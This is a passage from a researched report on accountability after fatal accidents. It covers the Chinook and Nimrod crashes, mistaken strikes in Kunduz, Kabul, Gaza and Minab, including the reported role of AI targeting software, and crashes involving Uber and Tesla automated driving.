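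| House of Lords committee, 2002 | Was the finding of negligence justified? | No |
| Lord Philip's review, 2011 | Did the evidence support the findings? | Set gross negligence aside |

The Scottish court used the ordinary civil standard, under which a cause only has to be more likely than not. The judge still thought the Board's theory about the climb involved a "speculative leap". So the objection to the finding did not depend entirely on the RAF's unusual rule.

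None of these bodies could overrule the RAF. *Their Greatest Disgrace*, a campaigner's account, complains that the RAF ignored the Lords. The MoD repeatedly answered that it would reconsider only if new evidence emerged, although its critics mostly argued that the old evidence had never been sufficient. Philip and colleagues found that when officials first put the matter to the defence secretary in 1995, they did not tell him about the rule or about the disagreement between the Board and the commanders.

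In July 2011, Defence Secretary Liam Fox accepted the review's recommendations. The Defence Council, the MoD's top formal body, ordered that the finding "be set aside", and Fox apologised in Parliament to the pilots' families, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011).

### The families' campaign in 2025 and 2026

The 2011 review cleared the pilots without establishing why the helicopter crashed. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents more than 55 relatives of 25 of the dead, now wants a judge-led inquiry into whether the MoD put the victims on an aircraft it knew to be unsafe. The campaign's *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (2026) quotes MoD test staff as calling the aircraft "positively dangerous" in internal memos. According to campaigners cited in Scottish Legal News' *Chinook crash legal challenge against MoD thrown out*,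 Boscombe Down reportedly repeated its concerns on the day of the crash.

The government has refused an inquiry. Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters* (2025) records that in November 2025 the defence minister Louise Sandher-Jones said the crash had been "extensively investigated", including in two independent, judge-led processes. She was right about the number of investigations, but only the Public Accounts Committee focused mainly on the aircraft's entry into service, and it was not set up to find the cause of the crash.

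Sources disagree about how far the original Board looked into airworthiness. An opinion article on PoliticsHome argues that the Board did not meaningfully examine it. Philip and colleagues thought this criticism unjustified. They believed the Board had taken the engine-control problems seriously but left them out of its report because nothing positively linked them to the crash.

Ministers met the families in December 2025 and agreed to review their evidence, but did not promise an inquiry. The families then went to court, and in July 2026 Mr Justice Butcher refused to let the case proceed because they had brought it too late. According to Forces News' *'Absolutely heartbroken': Chinook crash victim's daughter responds after legal claim thrown out*, he said they could have known of any failure to investigate from the 2011 review, and had shown no "cogent grounds" for suing more than 14 years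 later. He did not decide whether the helicopter was airworthy. The campaign says in its *FAQs* that it has appealed and will go to the European Court of Human Rights.

The MoD has been conducting an internal review and plans to lay its findings before Parliament. *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM* (Baker, 2026) reports the families' objection that the ministry "cannot be allowed to mark its own homework". Fox, who ordered the 2011 review, has also called for a new review. He says the MoD may have misled him and the reviewers, according to a summary in Chinook Justice Campaign's *Chinook families mourn death of RAF chief test pilot*. In late October 2026 the campaign said the ministry had still answered none of its 335 questions. The campaign was also still asking to meet Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spoken in support of the families days before taking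 office.

### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the later review, called the cause "a pure technical failure" in a speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013). Fuel had leaked and touched an exposed pipe that carried hot air from the engines.

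The danger had built up over decades. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints part of the review's summary, which lists two relevant changes by the manufacturer, British Aerospace. It added an extra air-conditioning unit, fed by hot air, in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a "wake up call".

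From September 2002, MoD regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. This is a structured argument that identifies the hazards that could destroy the aircraft, assesses how serious they are and shows how the operator will control them. On the Nimrod, it should have drawn attention to a place where fuel could reach a hot pipe and where there was no fire protection. Three organisations shared the work between 2001 and 2005:

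- BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, drew up the first two phases.
- The MoD's Nimrod project team completed the third.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

The duct on the other Nimrod burst while this work was still going on, yet the safety case missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. He assigned substantial responsibility for its failure to BAE Systems and a share to QinetiQ. Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site, quotes him explaining that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, although its purpose was to test that assumption.

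### Ten names and a savings target

Haddon-Cave's review, published in October 2009, criticised five people from the MoD, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. The two most senior were four-star officers. One was General Sir Sam Cowan, who became the first Chief of Defence Logistics in 1999 and had to merge the support organisations of the Army, Navy and RAF. In 2000 he set a target of cutting costs by 20 percent by 2005. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* describes Haddon-Cave as scathing about the target. The MoD and its contractors were preparing the safety case during almost exactly the same years as the cuts.

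The Independent summarised the review as concluding that the MoD had sacrificed essential safety to save money. The chain of blame is longer here than in any of the American cases. The criticism of Cowan, who did not design the pipe or write the safety case, was that savings on that scale drew the organisation's attention away from safety. This is also harder to prove than a missed inspection, because other managers working under the same target might have produced a sound safety case.

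Even so, none of the ten people blamed was a minister, although the merger Cowan carried out was government policy.

### Why the Nimrod review reached higher

Haddon-Cave's independence seems to be only part of the explanation. He was a leading aviation lawyer with no military career to protect, whereas the Chinook finding came from commanders who were also responsible for keeping the Chinook fleet in service. The Public Accounts Committee questioned their "perceived objectivity" for that reason, without doubting their integrity. But independent people also led the later Chinook inquiries, and they took the blame off the pilots without placing it on anyone more senior. Independence may be enough to overturn an unfair finding against an operator, but on this evidence it is not enough to hold the procurers responsible.

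The terms of reference explain more. The government asked Haddon-Cave to assess "where responsibility lies for any failures" and to examine how safety cases were compiled, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. It asked Lord Philip only about evidence relating to the Board's findings, and the Lords committee asked only whether the finding of negligence was justified. Lord Philip and the committee could answer their questions fully without deciding who should have grounded the Mark 2. If an AI agent lost a hospital's records and the hospital asked investigators only whether the clerk had followed the approval procedure, they could clear the clerk without examining the software company.

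One Chinook inquiry, by the Public Accounts Committee, did cover procurement. It criticised how the MoD had specified, bought and tested the engine software, and found the ministry's assurances of safety unconvincing. The MoD replied that the aircraft had arrived on time, under budget and with better performance than the RAF had asked for. None of the officials involved is known to have been sanctioned. Unlike Haddon-Cave, the committee could not point to a technical failure that had clearly brought the aircraft down.

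Both aircraft had a paper trail, so having one mattered less than might be expected. The Nimrod safety case showed which organisation had done which part of the work, so Haddon-Cave could match failures to people. The Chinook's signed releases likewise showed who had approved the aircraft, but they also gave the signatories a defence, because the releases adopted the limits that the testers had recommended. The people responsible for the Nimrod safety case had no comparable defence, because it had missed the hazard altogether.

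The Nimrod fire started in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection system, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Nobody could plausibly say that better flying would have prevented it. The Chinook's pilots, by contrast, were flying fast and low towards high ground, so a finding against them was plausible, though unproven. Since 1997, partly because of the Chinook controversy, ministers had also barred Boards of Inquiry from assigning blame or negligence for deaths, so a Board could not have found the Nimrod's pilots negligent.

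Two crashes are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. The known cause and the broad terms of reference seem the most important, because no Chinook inquiry had both. BAE Systems disputed that the cause was known, saying after the review that it "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But investigators can be unsure exactly how a fire began and still know that the aircraft, not its crew, was at fault. In the Chinook case they did not know whether the aircraft or the crew was at fault, and the two commanders resolved that uncertainty by blaming the pilots.

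AI agents could leave either kind of record. If a company keeps full logs of its agent's actions and the user's approvals, investigators can tell what the agent did from what the user approved. Without those logs, the user's approval may be the only act they can establish, and a manager could reason as Day did, inferring that the user was at fault from the duty the user had.

### Named but not punished

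The Nimrod review named more senior people than any other inquiry described so far, but it had no power to punish them. Haddon-Cave said he had named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia. He judged their conduct against what could reasonably be expected of someone in their rank and role. That test suits a public report, but a criminal court would have needed much more, including proof that a particular person's failure had caused the deaths.

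None of the ten, and neither company, is known to have been prosecuted, court-martialled or fined. The legal defence that protects American contractors applies only in the United States, so it does not explain this. Time is a likelier reason in Cowan's case. The review came out nine years after he set the savings target, and a military cannot remove a retired general from his post. The British military could still have formally rebuked him, as the US Navy did with a retired vice admiral after the Bonhomme Richard fire.

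The institutional changes were more substantial. Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, and in 2010 the MoD created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military flying. The Chinook dispute helped change how the services investigate accidents. In 2008 a new system of Service Inquiries separated investigations from the operational chain of command, and in April 2011 the MoD set up a professional accident investigation branch for all three services. These reforms met the main criticisms that Hine's working party had made in 1983.

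The RAF could not put the Chinook's dead pilots on trial, so the finding of gross negligence was its final judgement on them. Philip and colleagues noted that the finding also affected the families' rights to compensation, although the families told them that money was not their motive. The pilots' relatives therefore suffered materially from a finding that the RAF should never have made, while the officials and executives whom Haddon-Cave named were publicly criticised but faced no known legal penalty.

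## Mistaken strikes in Kunduz, Kabul, Gaza and Minab

Relatives of the Chinook and Nimrod crews could lobby ministers and go to court. Foreign civilians bereaved by a mistaken strike rarely have much chance to do either, and the military that carried out the strike usually decides for itself whether anyone did wrong. The American military disciplined 16 people over a strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and nobody over a strike in Kabul in 2021. Israel penalised five officers over an attack on an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024. By 5 December 2026 the United States had announced no penalties over the missiles that hit a school in Minab, Iran, that February.

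### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the region, published a redacted report in April 2016 that described a chain of errors. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Then the equipment that should have sent the crew updates in flight failed. The target coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that matched the description. They gave its location to their headquarters just before firing. Headquarters had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there matched the location to the hospital in time.

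All 16 people received administrative action, and none faced a court-martial. The Los Angeles Times reported these penalties in April 2016:

| Penalty | People |
|---|---|
| Suspension from command and removal from Afghanistan | 1 officer |
| Letter of reprimand | 7 |
| Letter of counselling | 6 |
| Retraining | 2 |

The 16 included officers and enlisted personnel, among them members of the gunship's crew and special forces soldiers. Anonymous officials told the Associated Press in March 2016 that none was a general, but Central Command said in April that the 16 included a general officer. The April statement is more reliable because the command made it on the record about its own cases. The command did not name the general or say which ranks received which penalties, so outsiders can't tell whether the general received a reprimand or something milder.

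The Kunduz penalties reached more senior officers than the Vincennes penalties did, but they were light for 42 deaths. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion, but it does not reduce their pay or confine them. Médecins Sans Frontières called the penalties inadequate and asked for an independent international investigation, which never took place.

### Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew fired a missile at a Toyota it had followed around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the crew believed the car held explosives for another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

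The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake in mid-September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike, found no violation of the law of war and called it an honest mistake. The crew was looking for a white Toyota because of earlier intelligence, so they mistook ordinary errands for attack preparations. The teams also communicated badly and feared that people would die if they waited. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought observers could easily have missed the child in real time.

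Said recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders. The four-star generals who headed Central Command and Special Operations Command also recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice that December. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the process had broken down and that nobody had been negligent, committed misconduct or led poorly. The Pentagon's reason for punishing nobody was an example of what Thompson calls the problem of many hands.

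General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said in September that he was fully responsible for the strike. Three months later he was one of the two generals who recommended no penalties.

The two Afghan strikes seem to support the idea that militaries punish operators who break rules. Central Command found that some of those involved at Kunduz had broken the rules of engagement, whereas Said found no such breach in Kabul. But both findings came from inside the armed forces. A stricter reviewer could have described the Kabul error more narrowly, as Thompson suggests, and asked whose job it was to challenge the identification during those eight hours.

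### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024 Israeli drones attacked three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, one after another. They killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its route with the Israeli military, but the details had not reached the drone operators, who thought they had seen a gunman with the convoy. The military announced penalties four days later:

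| Rank | Post | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Fire support commander of a brigade | Dismissal from post |
| Colonel (reserve) | Chief of staff of the same brigade | Dismissal from post |
| Colonel | Brigade commander | Formal reprimand |
| Brigadier general | Division commander | Formal reprimand |
| Major general | Head of Southern Command | Formal reprimand |

Blame reached the general in charge of the whole Gaza front, but higher-ranking officers received lighter penalties. The two men who lost their posts had been directly involved in the attack, which the military said had violated its own procedures. Their superiors kept their commands. World Central Kitchen objected that the military could not credibly investigate itself. No one is known to have been prosecuted over the strike.

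Militaries rarely act this fast. The dead included citizens of Australia, Britain, Poland and the United States, whose governments demanded an explanation. Their pressure probably mattered more than the number of deaths, since the strike in Kabul killed more people but led to no penalties.

### The civilian casualty files

Most mistaken strikes get far less attention than these. In December 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times published an analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

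The records may not show every punishment. The assessments were meant to establish whether a report was credible, and the military rejected most reports at that stage. A commander could also have reprimanded someone in a separate file. Even so, 1,300 records without a penalty suggest that Kunduz is a poor guide to the usual outcome. Militaries therefore seem to punish mistaken airstrikes less often than famous cases suggest, since the documented penalties cluster in the few strikes that received worldwide attention.

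### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning at least two American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, identified by name at least 157 people who were killed, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, and earlier reports gave higher figures.

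The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), satellite images show that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. It later gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the military's target data, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. Officers there used the data to produce the coordinates.

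At least three organisations could have caught the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have updated the entry, although Iran's navy had not been among its main priorities. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Central Command was responsible for verifying what it received. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that an analyst had recorded in 2019 that the site was a school, but in a database that was not connected to the one used for targeting.

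Whoever launched the missiles used coordinates that other people had supplied, so the operator had little to do with this error. The question of blame starts with the staff who prepared and checked the target.

In a similar failure in 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead, killing three people. The following year the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The case shows that a government can trace a targeting error to particular intelligence staff and penalise them, at least when the victims' country is powerful.

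Staff cuts may have removed another check. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and cut the staff. An official quoted in a broadcast carried by WHYY, a Philadelphia public broadcaster, said the cuts had shrunk the central office by 90 percent and the team at the Middle East command by two-thirds. More than 45 senators raised the cuts in a letter to Hegseth, the Associated Press reported. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the departed staff would have reviewed this target, but finding schools near military sites was the kind of work they did.

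### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is targeting software made by the American company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can suggest targets, rank them, and propose which unit should strike and with what weapon. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents.

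It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Albergotti's sources said the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. The base in Minab was fixed and familiar, so it had probably been on Central Command's target list for years. Military lawyers review that list, and people check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel, but they have no reason to ask unless they notice something odd.

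The Decoder gives AI a larger role, reporting that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. A single team working round the clock would have had less than a minute and a half to check each one. The Pentagon has many teams, and they had studied some of the targets for years, so the actual time per target must have been longer. Still, the calculation shows how checking can become the weak point when software speeds up planning.

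The US military may be unable to tell from its own records whether AI was used in the Minab strike. In March, a spokesperson asked about another deadly strike said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific attacks, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is also true of Minab, investigators may be able to identify the officers who approved the target but not any AI suggestions they followed.

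### The unreleased review

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. The Pentagon's own investigation soon pointed to the United States, but its findings have emerged only through leaks:

- **March:** The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that outdated intelligence had caused a targeting mistake.
- **April:** investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, according to a later report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. An official said the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers.
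- **May:** the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- **July:** after more than 120 days, the administration had still neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported.
- **September:** Bloomberg described the contents of the review, citing officials involved in it.
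- **October:** Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the review until after the elections of 3 November.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's September account. Investigators reportedly found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes further by naming only AI. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the October account, in which the review had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported the delay.

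A month after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published the review. No one involved is known to have been penalized, whether at the intelligence agencies, Central Command or the companies behind the software. The Pentagon did label Anthropic's military product a supply chain risk, but because of a separate dispute over how the armed forces could use it. In September a member of Congress filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school, but the resolution is an accusation and carries no penalty by itself.

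The delay may affect who is punished, because some of the officers may retire first, as Cowan did. Crust News also cites a CNN report that the Pentagon never ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. Without that review, investigators would find it harder to trace the old label to a person.

### Blaming people, software or the process

Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They argue that AI probably would not have made this error, because a simple internet search would have revealed the school. The officials quoted by The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. Bloomberg's account of the review, six months later, includes overreliance on AI among the factors.

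These claims conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct a database error that was already years old when the war began. Overreliance on AI would explain why nobody caught it in February, if officers assumed that software handling so much data had already checked the entries. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, warned in Albergotti's article that reliance on machines could cut short human review. The later account should probably carry more weight on this point because it reportedly comes from officials involved in the full review, though it is still an anonymous summary of an unpublished document.

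Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the main problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets, not whether AI was involved. Crootof argues that blaming the technology would leave that process in place, and that having a human approve each strike would not fix it because of automation bias. Crootof's example, the Vincennes, is weak because Aegis had the correct data, but the general argument does not depend on it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly criticises the public debate for treating AI as a separate source of error instead of as part of a larger targeting system.

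Crootof's argument applies equally to blaming "humans". If the humans are thousands of unnamed analysts, the accusation is too broad to lead to a sanction. If investigators blame the last officer who approved the coordinates, that officer could become a moral crumple zone, penalised for missing an error in data they had been told to trust. Neither approach blames the officials who decided how many targets to strike on the first day, how many people would check them, and which databases to connect.

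The companies can also blame the human decision-maker. Amnesty International USA complained that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, and shifted the blame to the unnamed person who made the final decision. He may well not have known, since a supplier often cannot see what a military customer does with its product.

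But institutions can also blame the process to excuse everyone. The Pentagon's spokesman did so over the Kabul strike, where the Pentagon's view was that no person had failed because the process had. Crootof avoids this by asking for leaders to be held accountable for reckless choices about how the process works. In the Minab case, the staff cuts are the clearest candidate for such a choice, because somebody ordered them and the review reportedly lists them as a cause.

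### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible. Much of the disagreement is about what those responsible knew and how careless they were.

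Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians or against a school that is not a military objective. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a school. The officer's liability depends on what he or she believed:

1. If the officer knew it was a working school, with no military use, the strike was a war crime.
2. If the officer suspected that it might be a school and approved the strike without checking, lawyers disagree. Some treat this kind of recklessness as enough for a war crime, while others require actual intent or knowledge.
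3. If the officer sincerely believed that it was a barracks because the database said so, the strike was generally not a war crime, even if a careful officer would have checked.

The American military relied on this distinction after Kunduz. Central Command accepted that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crime" is normally reserved for intentional acts. Amnesty International (2026) places Minab in or near the second category. It argues that if American forces failed to take required precautions, they recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which investigators should treat as a possible war crime.

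A state also has a duty to take precautions before it attacks. As Lawfare explains, the US military has often studied daily life around a target and kept lists of places not to strike. A state can breach this duty without any individual having committed a crime. Crootof supports the high bar for criminal liability but argues that it leaves a gap, because neither international nor American law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians. Crootof therefore proposes a separate compensation system that would not require proof of intent.

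Large organisations make intent especially hard to prove because the people who know the relevant facts are often not the people who make the decisions. According to the Decoder, the analyst who knew about the school did not choose the target, and the officers who chose it never saw the analyst's note. A prosecutor can't combine what one person knew with what another person did. Command responsibility does not help either, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime.

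The law of war crimes does not explain the lack of lesser penalties, however. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which covers negligence, and a reprimand requires even less proof. If nobody is penalized over Minab, officials will have either chosen not to use these powers or found no individual negligent. Crust News quoted Trump as saying "Nobody did that on purpose," which would be a defense against a charge of murder but not of negligent dereliction.

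### Port Shuaiba

The victims' nationality cannot fully explain the missing penalties, because the Army has also blamed nobody for the deaths of six of its own soldiers. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, killing the six soldiers and wounding 35 people. Commanders had moved the post there from a nearby base before the war to spread American forces out.

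The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded.

The Army's report on the attack, which the Associated Press obtained on 2 December, is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. It concludes that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, according to the AP's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The readable parts recommend commendations for the soldiers' response but no disciplinary action. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) also reported that the investigation neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline.

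Sworn statements in the same report contradict its conclusion. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) describes several of them:

- Soldiers had asked for a system to counter drones, and the Army told them it was "not a priority" for the site.
- A unit had asked for materials to strengthen the cover over the tin-roofed command post. The Army refused because it had assigned them to another location.
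- Small drones had hovered over the port the night before, and soldiers thought they were testing the defences.

One officer, Major Billy Key, told reporters that he had passed a warning about the small drones up the chain of command and knew of no action in response. The cases of Koster and the two generals at Camp Bastion suggest that someone above the soldiers at Port Shuaiba should have been at risk of a sanction. Commanders could defend the move on the grounds that concentrating troops at one large base would also have been dangerous. A penalty could still follow, but the report gives commanders no reason to impose one.

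The inquiry was also not independent. US Army Central opened it, and officers told the Associated Press that the two generals who carried out the move were following orders from US Army Central and Central Command. The officers also said the generals knew the port lacked defences against drones.

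## Crashes of automated cars, with and without a driver

Crashes of automated cars show what happens to blame when a car has no human operator. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2018 Uber was testing a car that drove itself on mapped routes, with an employee in the driver's seat to step in if it failed. By 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. The Uber employee and the Tesla drivers were operators in the same sense as the crew of a Patriot battery. A Cruise taxi had no operator on board, and Cruise was both its developer and its deployer.

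### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
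2. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.
3. Vasquez, who had been looking down for about five seconds, looked up about one second before impact.
4. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

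According to a preliminary finding quoted in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019), the system was not designed to alert the operator. But Vasquez had a clear view, and in a police test under the same lighting, an officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. Records showed that Vasquez's account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

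It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. The company had no safety division and no manager responsible only for the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators using phones against the rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

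Those 18 cases suggest that Uber could have foreseen the distraction. By Thompson's standard, the company should have planned for such a common error, but it removed the second person who might have noticed it.

After the McCain collision, by contrast, the NTSB had put the Navy's poor oversight ahead of the crew's mistakes, most likely because the sailors were trying to follow orders on a confusing system, while Vasquez was apparently breaking a rule.

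### The plea and the decision not to charge Uber

Prosecutors decided whether to charge Uber first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, links the conflict to a public safety campaign. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. The NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety failings eight months later.

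The letter did not rule out charges against individual managers, but none is known to have been charged. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on another phone. One of them argued that with a single employee in each car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

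Both sides were partly right. Uber had Vasquez work alone at night, doing the kind of monitoring that Hawley had warned about in Patriot crews. But she could have kept her eyes on the road, so hers was not a pure case of the moral crumple zone. Prosecuting only her is harder to justify, because the NTSB had traced part of her distraction to Uber's choices.

Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and the company settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid Vasquez off. When it resumed testing that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. These changes addressed the failures but did not penalise anyone for them.

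### Tesla drivers in criminal court

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 mph, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. His was believed to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated system. He faced more than seven years in prison but received probation after pleading no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The terms included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*.

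A court hearing in December 2023 determined that Aziz Riad must also pay about $23,000 to the victims' families. On the same day, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix a defective system for checking that drivers using Autopilot were paying attention (*Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*, Fortune, 2023). A lawyer for one family said the crash would probably not have happened if Tesla had limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways. The recall came after the judge had sentenced Aziz Riad, and it doesn't prove that the defect caused this crash.

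A recent case in Texas is less favourable to the driver. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that he had Full Self-Driving on. The NTSB reported in July that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*). Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter, which carries two to 20 years in prison in Texas. Electrek reported that, according to the complaint, he had searched online in the weeks before the crash about Full Self-Driving not being aggressive enough.

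Prosecution is not automatic, however. In Washington State, police arrested a Tesla driver on suspicion of vehicular homicide after a death in 2024. The Spokesman-Review reported that nearly two years later prosecutors were still deciding whether to charge him.

Drivers who killed someone while using automation have received lighter sentences than the operator in Iran's Flight 752 case. No Tesla manager is known to have been charged over these crashes, and Tesla's main risk has come from civil suits.

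### The split of fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

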